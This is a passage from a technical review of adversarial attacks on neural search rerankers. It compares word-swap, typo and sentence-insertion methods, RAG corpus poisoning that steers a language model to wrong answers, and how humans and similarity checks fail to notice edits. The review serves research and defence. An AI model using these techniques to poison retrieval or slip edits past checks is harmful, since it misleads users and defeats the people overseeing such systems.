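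Karmakar and colleagues argue that a rise from rank 60 to rank 47 can matter in a system with several ranking stages, even though it would not bring a passage to the first screen of results. If the reranker passes only its top 50 passages to a slower model, the rise would put the passage among them. Karmakar and colleagues do not report how many passages reached the top ten.

### How much movement each edit bought

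The next table compares the number of edited words with the average movement. Raval and Verma measure movement as the number of non-relevant passages that overtook the target in a list of 50. Karmakar and colleagues measure it as places gained in a list of 100, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

| Study | Ranker | Edit | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raval and Verma | DRMM | 1 word replaced | 0.9 down |
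| Raval and Verma | KNRM | 1 word replaced | 11.5 down |
| Raval and Verma | KNRM | 5 words replaced | 21.4 down |
| Karmakar and colleagues | BERT | 1 word replaced | 4.6 up (2019), 2.1 up (2020) |
| Karmakar and colleagues | BERT | 1 word inserted, best of 20 positions | 13.0 up (2019), 9.5 up (2020) |
| Karmakar and colleagues | monoT5 | 1 word replaced | 7.5 up (2019), 4.3 up (2020) |
| Karmakar and colleagues | monoT5 | 1 word inserted, best of 20 positions | 11.8 up (2019), 8.0 up (2020) |
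| PRADA, white-box re-run | BERT | 8 to 9 words replaced | 17.8 up (2019), 20.1 up (2020) |

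## How word swaps compare with character, phrase and sentence edits

PRADA replaces whole words, but an attacker can also change single characters, rewrite phrases or add a new sentence. Adding a sentence moves a short passage much further up the ranking than swapping synonyms does. Changing a few characters can also raise a passage's rank a great deal, but most of the gain disappears when a different reranker scores the text.

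### How one character changes the tokens

BERT's tokenizer splits a word that is not in its vocabulary from left to right, each time taking the longest piece that matches a vocabulary entry. "Army" is a single token, but if an attacker changes it to "aruy", the tokenizer has to use shorter pieces, perhaps "ar" and "uy". The tokenizer also splits text at every punctuation mark, so "r;emaining" becomes at least three tokens.

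A reader can easily guess that "aruy" means "army", but the model receives fragments that occur in many unrelated words and must infer the meaning from context. A typo can therefore change the input more than a synonym, which usually has its own vector with a related meaning. Most typos would probably lower a document's score, so the attacker has to search for the few that raise it.

### What a few changed characters add

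In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such typos on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using passages from a search system. For each question, they planted five texts supporting a wrong answer. A retriever fetched 100 candidates, and a cross-encoder picked five to pass to the language model. To get the planted texts past the cross-encoder, the researchers had GPT-4o write each one, telling it to state the wrong answer immediately and stay on topic, and they put the question in front. A second phase, which needs full access to the cross-encoder, then changed individual characters to raise each text's score while leaving the wrong answer intact.

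The table shows what the character phase added for two cross-encoders, MiniLM and ELECTRA, on three sets of questions. Natural Questions comes from Google searches, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles. "Top five" is the share of the five chosen passages that were poisoned. "Wrong answers" is how often the language model Llama3-8B gave the attacker's answer.

| Reranker and questions | Characters changed | Top five, before (%) | Top five, after (%) | Wrong answers, before (%) | Wrong answers, after (%) |
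|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, Natural Questions | 5.3 (1.32%) | 55.9 | 84.2 | 63.0 | 72.2 |
| MiniLM, MS MARCO | 4.7 (1.23%) | 32.3 | 56.3 | 40.6 | 53.0 |
| MiniLM, HotpotQA | 1.4 (0.29%) | 81.8 | 88.8 | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| ELECTRA, Natural Questions | 4.0 (0.97%) | 59.9 | 78.0 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| ELECTRA, MS MARCO | 3.0 (0.79%) | 48.2 | 64.6 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| ELECTRA, HotpotQA | 1.0 (0.20%) | 77.8 | 82.1 | 67.4 | 68.0 |

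Changing one to four characters was enough against ELECTRA, while attacks on MiniLM took up to five. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, these edits raised the share of poisoned texts in the top five by 16 to 28 percentage points. On HotpotQA they added only four to seven points, because most of the poisoned texts already ranked high enough. The search stops once a text reaches a set score, which probably explains why the HotpotQA texts needed so few edits.

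The effect on the final answers was smaller, at most 12 points with Llama3-8B. One or two poisoned passages may already be enough to mislead the language model, so placing more of them in the top five would change little.

Character edits can also get a text past a reranker that would otherwise reject it. An older attack, which presents the correct answer as outdated, produced the wrong answer 3.0 per cent of the time on Natural Questions. The character phase raised this to 42.4 per cent by changing an average of 20 characters, about 5 per cent of the text.

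Yang and colleagues also tested typos optimised for one cross-encoder on the other, where the typos had little effect. The paper describes the attack as transferring well, and the poisoned texts did remain effective, but they were about as effective without the typos. On MS MARCO, texts with typos chosen for ELECTRA filled 32.5 per cent of MiniLM's top five, compared with 32.3 per cent for the same texts without typos. Typos chosen for MiniLM added three points to the share of ELECTRA's top five, compared with 16 for typos chosen for ELECTRA itself. On HotpotQA, typos chosen for the other model slightly reduced the share in both directions.

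The edits are also easier to see than one would expect from an average of 1 per cent. One published example begins "Attila decisively defeate/) the last remaining Roman rmy" and has about nine changed characters, roughly 4 per cent of the text. Like PRADA, the attack in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* avoids character edits because they are easy to catch. Yang and colleagues did not compare their typos with a synonym attack, so it is unclear which would raise the same text higher in the ranking.

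### Attacks that write new text

IDEM, by Chen and colleagues, inserts one sentence that connects the document to the query and leaves the original text unchanged. It gives BART, a language model trained to fill in blanks, the query followed by "It is known that", a blank, and the document. BART fills the blank up to 500 times, each time with at most 12 words. IDEM then tries every generated sentence at every sentence boundary in the document. A BERT model that predicts whether one text follows another scores each combination for coherence, and a surrogate ranker scores it for relevance. Unlike PRADA, IDEM uses the surrogate only to choose among finished sentences, so a poor surrogate should weaken the attack less.

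RL-MARA, the attack in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks*, combines edits of different sizes in one document. At each step it can replace a word using PRADA's method, rewrite a phrase with BART, or replace a sentence with a short string of chosen words. It learns which edits to make by reinforcement learning. An edit that lowers the surrogate's score earns a penalty of 1. Otherwise the reward is the ranking benefit divided by the number of words changed, plus a bonus for how natural ChatGPT rates the result. Without this division, the attack would tend to favour whole sentences, which usually have more effect but use more of the word budget. RL-MARA outperformed attacks limited to one size of edit on MS MARCO documents and ClueWeb09. *EMPRA* describes such reinforcement learning attacks as having a slight advantage but a much longer running time.

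EMPRA also adds a sentence, but derives it from one already in the document. It represents that sentence as a vector $E$ and moves it towards the vector $E_A$ of an anchor text, which is the query, the top-ranked document or the most similar sentence in that document:

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\nabla_E \cos(E_t, E_A), -\epsilon, \epsilon\right)$$

The step size $\eta$ is 0.1, and the clipping limits how far each coordinate can move, to keep the new sentence close in meaning to the old one. After each of 25 steps, a second model turns the vector back into words. PRADA also moves vectors before it chooses words, but it must then find an existing synonym for each vector, while EMPRA can produce any sentence that fits the new vector. EMPRA inserts the sentence in much the same way as IDEM. The ranker that selects the sentence doesn't have to imitate the target model.

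In *Led to Mislead* (2026), Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues present CRAFT, a method that trains large language models to write the added sentence directly. They first had Qwen3-32B write sentences for 10,000 passages, using the five top-ranked passages as context and revising each sentence up to five times based on the rank it achieved. They then trained their models on the 5,580 cases in which the passage had risen furthest. A final stage taught the models to prefer sentences that reached the top ten over the best ones that did not. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the share of mid-list passages reaching the top ten from 25.6 to 44.5 per cent. To attack a new passage, CRAFT samples several sentences and keeps the one that the target model ranks best. CRAFT can therefore add content that helped the competing passages, whereas word swaps can only replace words already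 in the document.

*EMPRA* compares how different methods edit a passage that originally ranked 91st for the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?". PRADA moved it to rank 49 with word swaps that produced "health care purveyor" and changed "minerals" to "metallurgical". IDEM moved it to rank 2 by adding "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins", which is fluent but bad medical advice. EMPRA moved it to rank 1 with a sentence that begins "During pregnancy, anyone can take a prenatal vitamin".

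### Results on 1,000 MS MARCO queries

Chen and colleagues tested PRADA and IDEM against MiniLM on passages ranked 51st to 100th, and *EMPRA* later added results for its own attack and GPT-4 on the same setup. *EMPRA*'s PRADA figures are identical to theirs, so the two papers provide only one measurement of PRADA. The attacks that rely on a surrogate model used one trained with 6,837 queries to the target.

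Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, here GPT-2. If GPT-2 gave every word a probability of one in 40, the perplexity would be 40. Lower values usually mean more fluent text, and the original passages averaged 37.3.

| Attack | Success (%) | Reached top ten (%) | Average rise (places) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 77.9 | 3.5 | 23.2 | 94.4 |
| Tokens chosen by the method of Wang and colleagues | 98.7 | 81.3 | 67.3 | 107.9 |
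| GPT-4 rewrite | 94.1 | 65.0 | 49.9 | 49.0 |
| Query copied to the start | 100.0 | 86.9 | 70.3 | 45.4 |
| IDEM | 99.7 | 87.4 | 70.3 | 36.4 |
| EMPRA | 99.9 | 95.6 | 72.5 | 34.4 |

PRADA's success rate is 22 percentage points below EMPRA's, but its share of passages reaching the top ten is 92 points lower. PRADA brought 0.02 per cent of passages ranked 996th to 1,000th into the top ten, compared with 54.3 per cent for IDEM and 64.9 per cent for EMPRA.

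Copying the query to the start of the passage worked about as well as IDEM. Much of the effect of sentence attacks may therefore come from adding query words or close paraphrases, which requires no knowledge of the model. IDEM's advantage is mainly that its text is harder to detect, since it is more fluent and does not repeat the query outright.

Position also affects the result. With the best surrogate, IDEM put its sentence at the start of 84 per cent of these passages. When Bigdeli and colleagues built their training data, the start was the best position for 63 per cent of mid-list passages, and 72.9 per cent of those reached the top ten. When the best position was after the fourth sentence or later, only 22.4 per cent did. This matches Wang and colleagues' finding that edits at the start have the most effect. However, Bigdeli and colleagues' two groups of passages may differ in other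 ways, such as length.

Sentence attacks also depended less on a good surrogate. When the surrogate was trained only on Natural Questions, without any of the target's results, IDEM still brought 65.3 per cent of passages into the top ten and EMPRA 74.3 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for PRADA. The share for Wang and colleagues' token attack fell by almost half, to 43.4 per cent, presumably because its search relies on the surrogate's gradients.

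### Results on CRAFT's test queries

*Led to Mislead* re-ran the attacks against the same MiniLM reranker, but on 200 other MS MARCO queries. It also includes AttChain, the attack from *Attack-in-the-Chain* in which a language model rewrites the document step by step. RL-MARA is missing because its code is not public and, according to Bigdeli and colleagues, its description is not detailed enough to reproduce it. The next table again covers passages ranked 51st to 100th, but its perplexity figures also include passages from the bottom of the list. The original texts had a perplexity of 45.1.

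| Attack | Tokens edited | Success (%) | Reached top ten (%) | Average rise (places) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 13.1 | 59.8 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 118.4 |
| Tokens chosen by the method of Wang and colleagues | 11.6 | 76.3 | 12.9 | 22.6 | 135.3 |
| IDEM | 11.6 | 97.3 | 32.1 | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| AttChain | 38.8 | 92.1 | 34.5 | 47.9 | 46.5 |
| EMPRA | 29.8 | 99.4 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 40.0 |
| CRAFT, 70-billion-parameter version | 19.9 | 99.4 | 44.5 | 59.7 | 42.5 |

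IDEM adds twelve new words about the query, while PRADA replaces about a dozen words throughout the passage with synonyms. PRADA edited slightly more tokens, yet IDEM brought about 27 times as many passages into the top ten, so the size of the edit can't explain the gap.

All the attacks did worse here than in the earlier experiment, and the share of passages that EMPRA brought into the top ten fell from 95.6 to 43.5 per cent. The choice of queries is one likely reason. CRAFT's training data came from the 875 queries, out of 1,000, for which at least one generated sentence had produced a large rise. The other 125 are all in the test set and make up 62.5 per cent of it, compared with 12.5 per cent of the original sample. Results were higher on queries from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, which did not go through this filter. EMPRA brought 78.7 per cent of passages into the top ten and CRAFT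 79.5 per cent, while PRADA still reached only 1.6 per cent.

CRAFT beats EMPRA by about one percentage point on mid-list passages, a modest gain given that it requires training a very large model on the target's rankings. Its lead is larger at the bottom of the list, where it brought 22.2 per cent of the MS MARCO passages into the top ten, compared with 12.2 per cent for AttChain, 10.7 per cent for EMPRA and none for PRADA.

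Measured by perplexity, PRADA's text was also much less fluent than the text from any attack that writes sentences. Perplexity probably overstates the fluency of the added sentences slightly, because a sentence that repeats words from the passage makes the rest of the passage easier to predict. That could be why EMPRA's altered texts have lower perplexity than the originals, but it would not explain why PRADA's perplexity is more than twice that of the original text.

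### Transfer to a reranker based on a large language model

*Led to Mislead* also tested the altered passages on RankZephyr, a reranker built on a language model with seven billion parameters. Unlike a cross-encoder, RankZephyr receives 20 passages at once and outputs an order for them. It ranks longer lists in overlapping groups. The attacks had chosen their edits for MiniLM, so this tests how well those edits transfer to another model. Negative numbers in the table mean that passages fell in the ranking on average.

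| Attack | Success, MS MARCO (%) | Top ten, MS MARCO (%) | Average rise, MS MARCO | Success, TREC 2019 (%) | Top ten, TREC 2019 (%) | Average rise, TREC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 25.4 | 0.3 | −1.6 | 23.9 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Tokens chosen by the method of Wang and colleagues | 27.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 40.5 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| IDEM | 67.4 | 9.6 | 19.1 | 76.0 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| EMPRA | 74.3 | 13.5 | 25.7 | 82.3 | 32.1 | 38.7 |
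| AttChain | 75.9 | 15.9 | 28.4 | 83.2 | 30.9 | 39.5 |
| CRAFT, 70-billion-parameter version | 88.7 | 19.0 | 37.9 | 91.0 | 41.1 | 47.1 |

PRADA's swaps did not transfer from MiniLM to RankZephyr. Only about a quarter of the passages rose, and the average passage fell. The results on the 2020 TREC queries were nearly the same, with 24.4 per cent rising and an average fall of 1.9 places. Sentence edits lost some of their effect but still worked, probably because RankZephyr also treats text about the query as a sign of relevance. An odd synonym may happen to raise MiniLM's score, but rerankers don't generally treat it as a sign of relevance.

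*Led to Mislead* takes the smaller rises as evidence that rerankers based on large language models are more robust. The experiment supports this only for edits made for another model. An attacker who tested synonyms or typos on RankZephyr itself might do much better. RankZephyr is also far smaller than the strongest language models of 2026.

The swaps transferred better to other cross-encoders, though still poorly. On the same MS MARCO queries, they raised the rank of 61.1 per cent of passages under DistilRoBERTa and 42.3 per cent under ELECTRA. At most 2.7 per cent reached the top ten, compared with 43.1 per cent for CRAFT under both models.

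### Whether word substitution is still competitive

As of 2026, pure word substitution is no longer competitive for an attacker who wants a short passage in the top ten. Chen and colleagues put PRADA at a disadvantage to CRAFT by running PRADA's search on the surrogate, while CRAFT tests its sentences on the target model. But PRADA would probably still have trailed CRAFT if it had been tested on the target. In a re-run by Karmakar and colleagues, PRADA raised passages by only 18 to 20 places on average, even with full access to BERT. A passage ranked between 51st and 100th needs to rise at least 41 places to reach the top ten.

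Synonym swaps are still useful when the attacker cannot lengthen the text or wants to avoid adding new claims. An added sentence can change a page's meaning, as the vitamin example shows. If the sentence answers the query, it may also make the page more relevant, so part of the rise would be justified.

The gap may also be smaller on full web pages. A 12-word sentence is about a fifth of an average MS MARCO passage but only about 3 per cent of the text that BERT can take from a long document. PRADA did much better on the mid-list documents in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks*, moving more than two thirds of them into the top ten. The comparisons with IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT all used passages, and Chen and colleagues leave longer documents to future work.

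## How researchers judge whether an edit is noticeable

Synonym swaps raise a page's ranking less than an added sentence does, so an attacker would choose them mainly to avoid notice. Whether they are hard to notice depends on how researchers define "imperceptible". An image edit is imperceptible if people see no difference when they compare the original and altered pictures side by side. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, point out that this test can't work for text, because anyone who compares the two versions can see the changed words. Research on text therefore uses the term for several weaker properties, and an edit can have some of them without the others.

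### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes four requirements for altered text. The text should share most of its wording with the original, keep the meaning, stay grammatical and give readers no reason to suspect tampering. Each sentence in the table is an altered version of the earlier example, "The clinic offers cheap flu vaccines to children every winter", and fails exactly one requirement.

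| Altered sentence | Few words changed | Same meaning | Grammatical | No sign of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each winter, kids can get low-cost flu jabs at the clinic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The clinic denies cheap flu vaccines to children every winter | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The clinic offer cheap flu vaccines to children every winter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The clinic proffers cheap flu vaccines to juveniles every winter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

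Most readers would take "offer" for an ordinary slip. "Proffers" and "juveniles" are correct English, but together they suggest a program with a thesaurus.

Each property of an edit needs its own measure. The perturbation percentage measures how many words changed, the similarity score is meant to measure whether the meaning stayed the same, and perplexity or a grammar checker measures fluency. Only human judges can judge whether a text looks tampered with. Wu and colleagues define an edit as imperceptible if the text keeps a similar meaning and evades spam detection, and they used human judges as an additional check.

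### What a similarity score measures

PRADA's altered documents had an average similarity score of 95.2 out of 100, which seems to show that they kept their meaning. But a text can score that high just because the attacker changed few words. Suppose an encoder simply added up the word vectors of a text with $n$ words, and each vector had length one and was at right angles to all the others. If an attacker replaces $k$ words with unrelated ones, the two texts still share $n - k$ vectors, and each sum has length $\sqrt{n}$. Their cosine is

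$$\frac{n-k}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n}} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

PRADA changed 4.0 per cent of the words in documents and 7.8 per cent in passages. This crude model therefore predicts scores of 96.0 for documents and 92.2 for passages, even though it assumes the replacements are unrelated to the original words. The measured scores were 95.2 and 93.2.

The close match is partly coincidence, because real word vectors are not at right angles. The encoder's score does depend partly on meaning. When an attack overwrote the first 50 words of a document, nearest neighbours gave a score of 94.3 and random words 90.9. But PRADA's swaps lowered the score by 1.2 points for each per cent of words changed, compared with only 0.7 for those random words. PRADA replaces the words that matter most to the ranker, which probably also matter more to the encoder. Its high score therefore seems to come from making few swaps,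 not from choosing close synonyms.

A similarity score can also stay high when an edit reverses the meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check in a working AI system that was meant to flag rewrites that changed an instruction. It flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one with a cosine of 0.96 that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug". These rewrites had cosines from 0.83 to almost 1, and 15 faithful rewrites had cosines from 0.87 to 0.99, so no threshold could have separated the two groups well.

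Changed quantities were even harder to detect than negations. In Frias's two sets of examples, the faithful rewrite had a higher cosine than the one with a changed quantity only 16 per cent of the time in one set and 7 per cent in the other, whereas random scores would have given 50 per cent. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), using a different encoder, gives an example in which adding "not" to a long sentence about the availability of grants left the cosine at 0.98, higher than the 0.96 for a two-word change that kept the sentence affirmative.

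Frias attributes such results to the way people write. Reversing a statement takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully usually replaces most of the words. In the clinic example, the original shares nine of 11 distinct words (82 per cent) with the version that uses "denies", but only four of 17 (24 per cent) with the version that uses "jabs". An encoder that responds mainly to shared words will rate the false "denies" version as closer to the original.

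Some encoders do better. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best encoders gave the paraphrase the higher score 79 to 90 per cent of the time. The test had only ten pairs per condition, and both encoders are newer than the one Wu and colleagues used. The problem also lies partly in what researchers expect these scores to measure. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of semantic similarity relies mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

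An attacker could set a stricter threshold, but the attack would succeed much less often. Morris and colleagues examined two synonym attacks on other language models and found that 38 per cent of the edits introduced grammatical errors. They then used human judgments to set thresholds that better preserved meaning and grammar, and the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four common substitution methods produce many invalid replacements, and that filtering by word or sentence cosine similarity doesn't reliably remove them. Wu and colleagues report no runs of PRADA with a word cosine similarity threshold above 0.5.

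A search over many possible edits can also find one that a check wrongly accepts. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore recommends attacking the checks themselves to find out how easily they fail.

### PRADA's human evaluation

Wu and colleagues took 40 queries from the document collection and nine documents for each query, which gave 360 originals. They added 360 versions altered by PRADA and 360 altered by the repetition attack, which overwrites part of the text with query words. Three labellers received all 1,080 documents in mixed order, rated the grammar from 1 to 5 and marked each document as attacked (0) or normal (1). In a separate round, they compared each altered document with its original and rated the meaning as completely consistent (2), partly relevant and still understandable (1) or not relevant (0). The table shows the average ratings, with Fleiss' kappa,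 a measure of agreement, in brackets.

| Documents | Grammar (1 to 5) | Judged normal (0 to 1) | Meaning kept (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.50 (0.373) | 0.88 (0.475) | – |
| PRADA | 3.23 (0.478) | 0.85 (0.486) | 1.37 (0.412) |
| Repetition | 1.69 (0.177) | 0.06 (0.647) | 0.43 (0.298) |

The labellers judged PRADA's documents normal almost as often as they did the originals. If each labeller judged every document, the gap is about 32 of the 1,080 judgments per group, which is small enough to be due to chance. The labellers recognized nearly all the stuffed documents.

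The ratings for meaning are much less favourable. The average was 1.37, so between 31 and 63 per cent of the ratings were below "completely consistent". When labellers could see the original, they often found that PRADA had changed its meaning, despite the high similarity score.

Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often labellers agree than they would by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

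$\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of judgments on the same document that agree. $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that would agree if the labellers assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Labellers judged PRADA's documents "normal" 85 per cent of the time and "attacked" 15 per cent of the time, so random labels in those proportions would agree 74.5 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A kappa of 0.486 therefore means that labellers agreed about 87 per cent of the time (0.745 + 0.486 × 0.255). When one labeller marked a PRADA document as attacked, a second did the same about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent by chance.

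Researchers usually call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate agreement. Here it means the labellers were reacting to something in the documents but often disagreed about individual ones. The kappa was nearly the same for the original documents, so some of those also looked attacked to more than one person. The low values for grammar are less worrying than they seem, because Fleiss' kappa counts ratings of 1 and 2 as full disagreement, even if both labellers thought the grammar was poor.

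The set-up may have made PRADA's edits easier to miss. At the collection's average length, 1,080 documents contain 1.2 million words and would take about 80 hours to read at 250 words per minute. Wu and colleagues do not say how much of each document the labellers saw or how long they spent on it. Labellers who skimmed would have missed many single-word changes. A third of the documents also contained long runs of repeated query words, and a few odd words may have looked harmless by comparison.

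### A test on short passages

Chen and colleagues, who developed the sentence-inserting attack IDEM, got a very different result for PRADA. Two computer science graduate students judged each of 32 original passages and 32 passages from each attack. They judged 69 per cent of the originals normal, but only 45 per cent of PRADA's passages. The figure was 64 per cent for passages with an IDEM sentence and 36 per cent for passages that began with a copy of the query.

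Each percentage comes from only 64 judgments, so the figures are rough. A version of IDEM that chose from fewer candidate sentences scored 78 per cent, higher than the untouched passages. Passages that began with nonsense tokens chosen by the method of Wang and colleagues scored 50 per cent, too close to PRADA's 45 per cent to say which attack is easier to spot. The 24-point gap between PRADA's passages and the originals is less likely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also checked the texts with Grammarly, which found about three times as many errors in PRADA's passages as in the originals.

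Text length probably explains much of the difference between the two human tests. Wu and colleagues tested only documents, where PRADA changes a smaller share of the words than in passages. A person can also read every word of a short passage. PRADA's edits are therefore probably hard to spot in a long web page but fairly easy in a short passage. The graduate students knew how ranking attacks work, which may also be why they suspected 31 per cent of the originals, against 12 per cent in Wu and colleagues' test.

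### Larger studies of word swaps

Other researchers have run larger human studies of similar word-swap attacks on text classifiers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people short reviews of films and services, some of them altered by one of nine word-swap attacks. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3 per cent of the attacked texts and 21.4 per cent of the originals. They suspected 61.5 per cent of the texts altered by TextFooler, which, like PRADA, takes its synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings. When participants suspected an attacked text, they identified 45 per cent of the changed words.

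These figures are probably too high for PRADA. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, and for most of the attacks they chose examples in which the share of changed words ranged evenly up to 40 per cent. Suspicion increased with that share.

Participants were more suspicious of unclear meaning than of bad grammar. They suspected 87 per cent of the attacked texts whose meaning they rated as not clear, but only 26 per cent of those they rated as very clear. They suspected 45 per cent of the attacked texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73 per cent of those in which they saw none, perhaps because they associated ordinary mistakes with human writers. If so, "constitution monarchy" on the page about Japan's government might look like carelessness, while a grammatical but strange word would attract more attention.

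Tonni and colleagues asked raters to score sentences from film reviews on a scale instead of giving a yes or no, from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Originals averaged 2.05 and attacked sentences 2.42, while those attacked with TextFooler averaged 2.24. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, raters suspected 27 per cent of the attacked sentences and 17 per cent of the originals. If every score above 1 counts, they suspected 71 and 61 per cent. The gap is ten percentage points either way, so the rate for attacked texts means little without the rate for originals.

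What raters know about a test also affects their answers. When Tonni and colleagues told a smaller group that most of the sentences were altered, the average suspicion score was 2.60, compared with 2.35 for raters who were not told this. Suspicion scores had almost no relation to any of 11 automatic measures of similarity between the altered and original sentences, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.02. Those measures did not include PRADA's encoder, but the result suggests that similarity scores are a poor substitute for asking people.

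### The spam-filter test

Wu and colleagues also ran the altered documents through a spam filter that Zhou and Pei published in 2009. The filter gives each page a "term spamicity" score and flags pages that score above a threshold. The table shows the percentage of documents flagged at four of the seven thresholds they tried.

| Threshold | Repetition | PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 81.0 | 7.1 |
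| 0.070 | 90.2 | 9.3 |
| 0.060 | 96.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.050 | 99.4 | 19.2 |

A filter that counts query words easily catches repetition, which adds dozens of them to one part of the page. A synonym swap usually adds none, so the count barely changes. BERT's score can still rise because it also depends on the other words. Even when a swap adds a query word, one extra occurrence is not unusual in ordinary text.

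Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the original documents the filter flagged, so it might have flagged some or all of the 7.1 to 19.2 per cent even without the edits. Without that figure, it is also impossible to tell which threshold a search engine could use without removing many honest pages. The result shows that PRADA gets past a filter for term spam, but not that it would get past detectors that check grammar or are trained on altered text.

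### Whether the attacker needs to hide the edits

All the human tests asked people to look for tampering, which web page visitors rarely do. Visitors also don't have the original to compare against, and they are used to rough text. PRADA's labellers gave even the untouched documents only 3.50 out of 5 for grammar. Real visitors would therefore probably suspect an attack less often than the participants did, but they might still leave a page that reads badly.

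In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question whether attackers need to hide their edits. Someone posting an abusive message has to get it past a filter and keep it understandable to readers. Writing "foo lish" for "foolish" may do both, although anyone can see the extra space. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the message and using few queries above making small edits or writing good text.

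Chen, Gao and colleagues built an attack from simple rules, such as inserting spaces, swapping letters and adding unrelated words. On a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, it fooled the detector 72.4 per cent of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time and needed 78.5 queries. On spam e-mails, the rules succeeded only 1.1 per cent of the time, and no other attack exceeded 2.2 per cent. They concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent and look natural.

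Dyrmishi and colleagues give that concession more weight, arguing that a phishing e-mail or a fake news story has to persuade its reader, so awkward wording can defeat its purpose even if it gets past the filter. Tonni and colleagues add the example of fake reviews, which are useless if readers dismiss them as computer-generated. The two sides mostly have different attackers in mind, and each side's argument is reasonable for those attackers.

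A web publisher falls between these cases. Publishers can rewrite their own pages freely, so they have no reason to limit the number of changed words. They usually want to preserve the meaning, because a clinic gains nothing from a page that gives the wrong price. Fluent text matters if the page has to win customers, but less if it earns advertising money as soon as someone opens it. Signs of tampering matter mainly if the search engine penalises pages for them. If a language model uses the page to answer questions, there may be no human reader to convince.

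Requiring an edit to preserve the meaning also helps researchers tell whether the ranker made a mistake. Any rise in rank is a mistake if the edited page means the same as the original, but the ranker may have been right to change the score if the meaning has changed. The rating of 1.37 out of 2 is therefore a bigger problem for conclusions about what BERT has learned than for a publisher who only wants more visitors.

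## What successful edits show about learned relevance

Attack papers often draw conclusions about what a model has learned, as well as about its security. If swapping a few synonyms moves a document up the ranking without changing how useful it is, the model seems to be responding to something other than relevance. Wang and colleagues, for example, present their attack partly as a way to uncover biases in BERT. This argument assumes that the edit did not make the document more relevant, and that the model responds to ordinary web text as it does to text that an attacker has optimised.

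### Whether the edit made the document more relevant

A direct test of whether an edit changes a document's relevance would show judges the query with either the original or the edited document and ask how well it answers the query. None of the three main studies of word-level attacks on BERT did this. Wu and colleagues asked labellers how closely the edited document kept the meaning of the original, but not how relevant either version was to the query. Karmakar and colleagues used only an automatic similarity score, and Wang and colleagues only limited the number of tokens edited.

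An edit can change a document's meaning and its relevance by different amounts. Replacing "children" with "toddlers" on the clinic's page changes its meaning slightly but makes it a much better match for the query "flu vaccine for toddlers". Replacing "winter" with "summer" changes its meaning more but leaves it about as relevant to "cheap flu vaccine". The labellers' ratings for preserved meaning therefore can't show how often PRADA changed a document's relevance.

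Some of the promoted documents were probably relevant from the start, although MS MARCO usually marks only one answer per query. For the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, which used the same passage collection, judges assessed about 215 passages per query. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) reports that they rated 26 per cent of these relevant or highly relevant, or about 56 per query. The judges assessed only passages that some search system had retrieved, so the share in a BM25 list may differ, but it is unlikely to be close to one in 100.

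Even if an edit leaves relevance unchanged, a rise in rank shows only that the model scored two equally relevant texts differently. The original score may have been wrong. For example, a relevant page that says "inexpensive jabs" might rank too low for the query "cheap flu vaccine", and changing its wording would correct the error.

Demotion attacks avoid most of these problems. Adding "acceptable" and four other stray tokens to a page does not remove the answer it contains, so a drop of dozens of places is hard to justify. But a gradient search chose these tokens, which raises doubts about the other assumption.

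### From optimised edits to ordinary text

A gradient search produces text that hardly ever occurs on the web, such as a page about dogs that begins with "tornadoes". A model could respond badly to such text and still rank ordinary pages for good reasons. To find out what a model uses on ordinary text, researchers need either unedited documents or edits chosen without looking at the model's scores.

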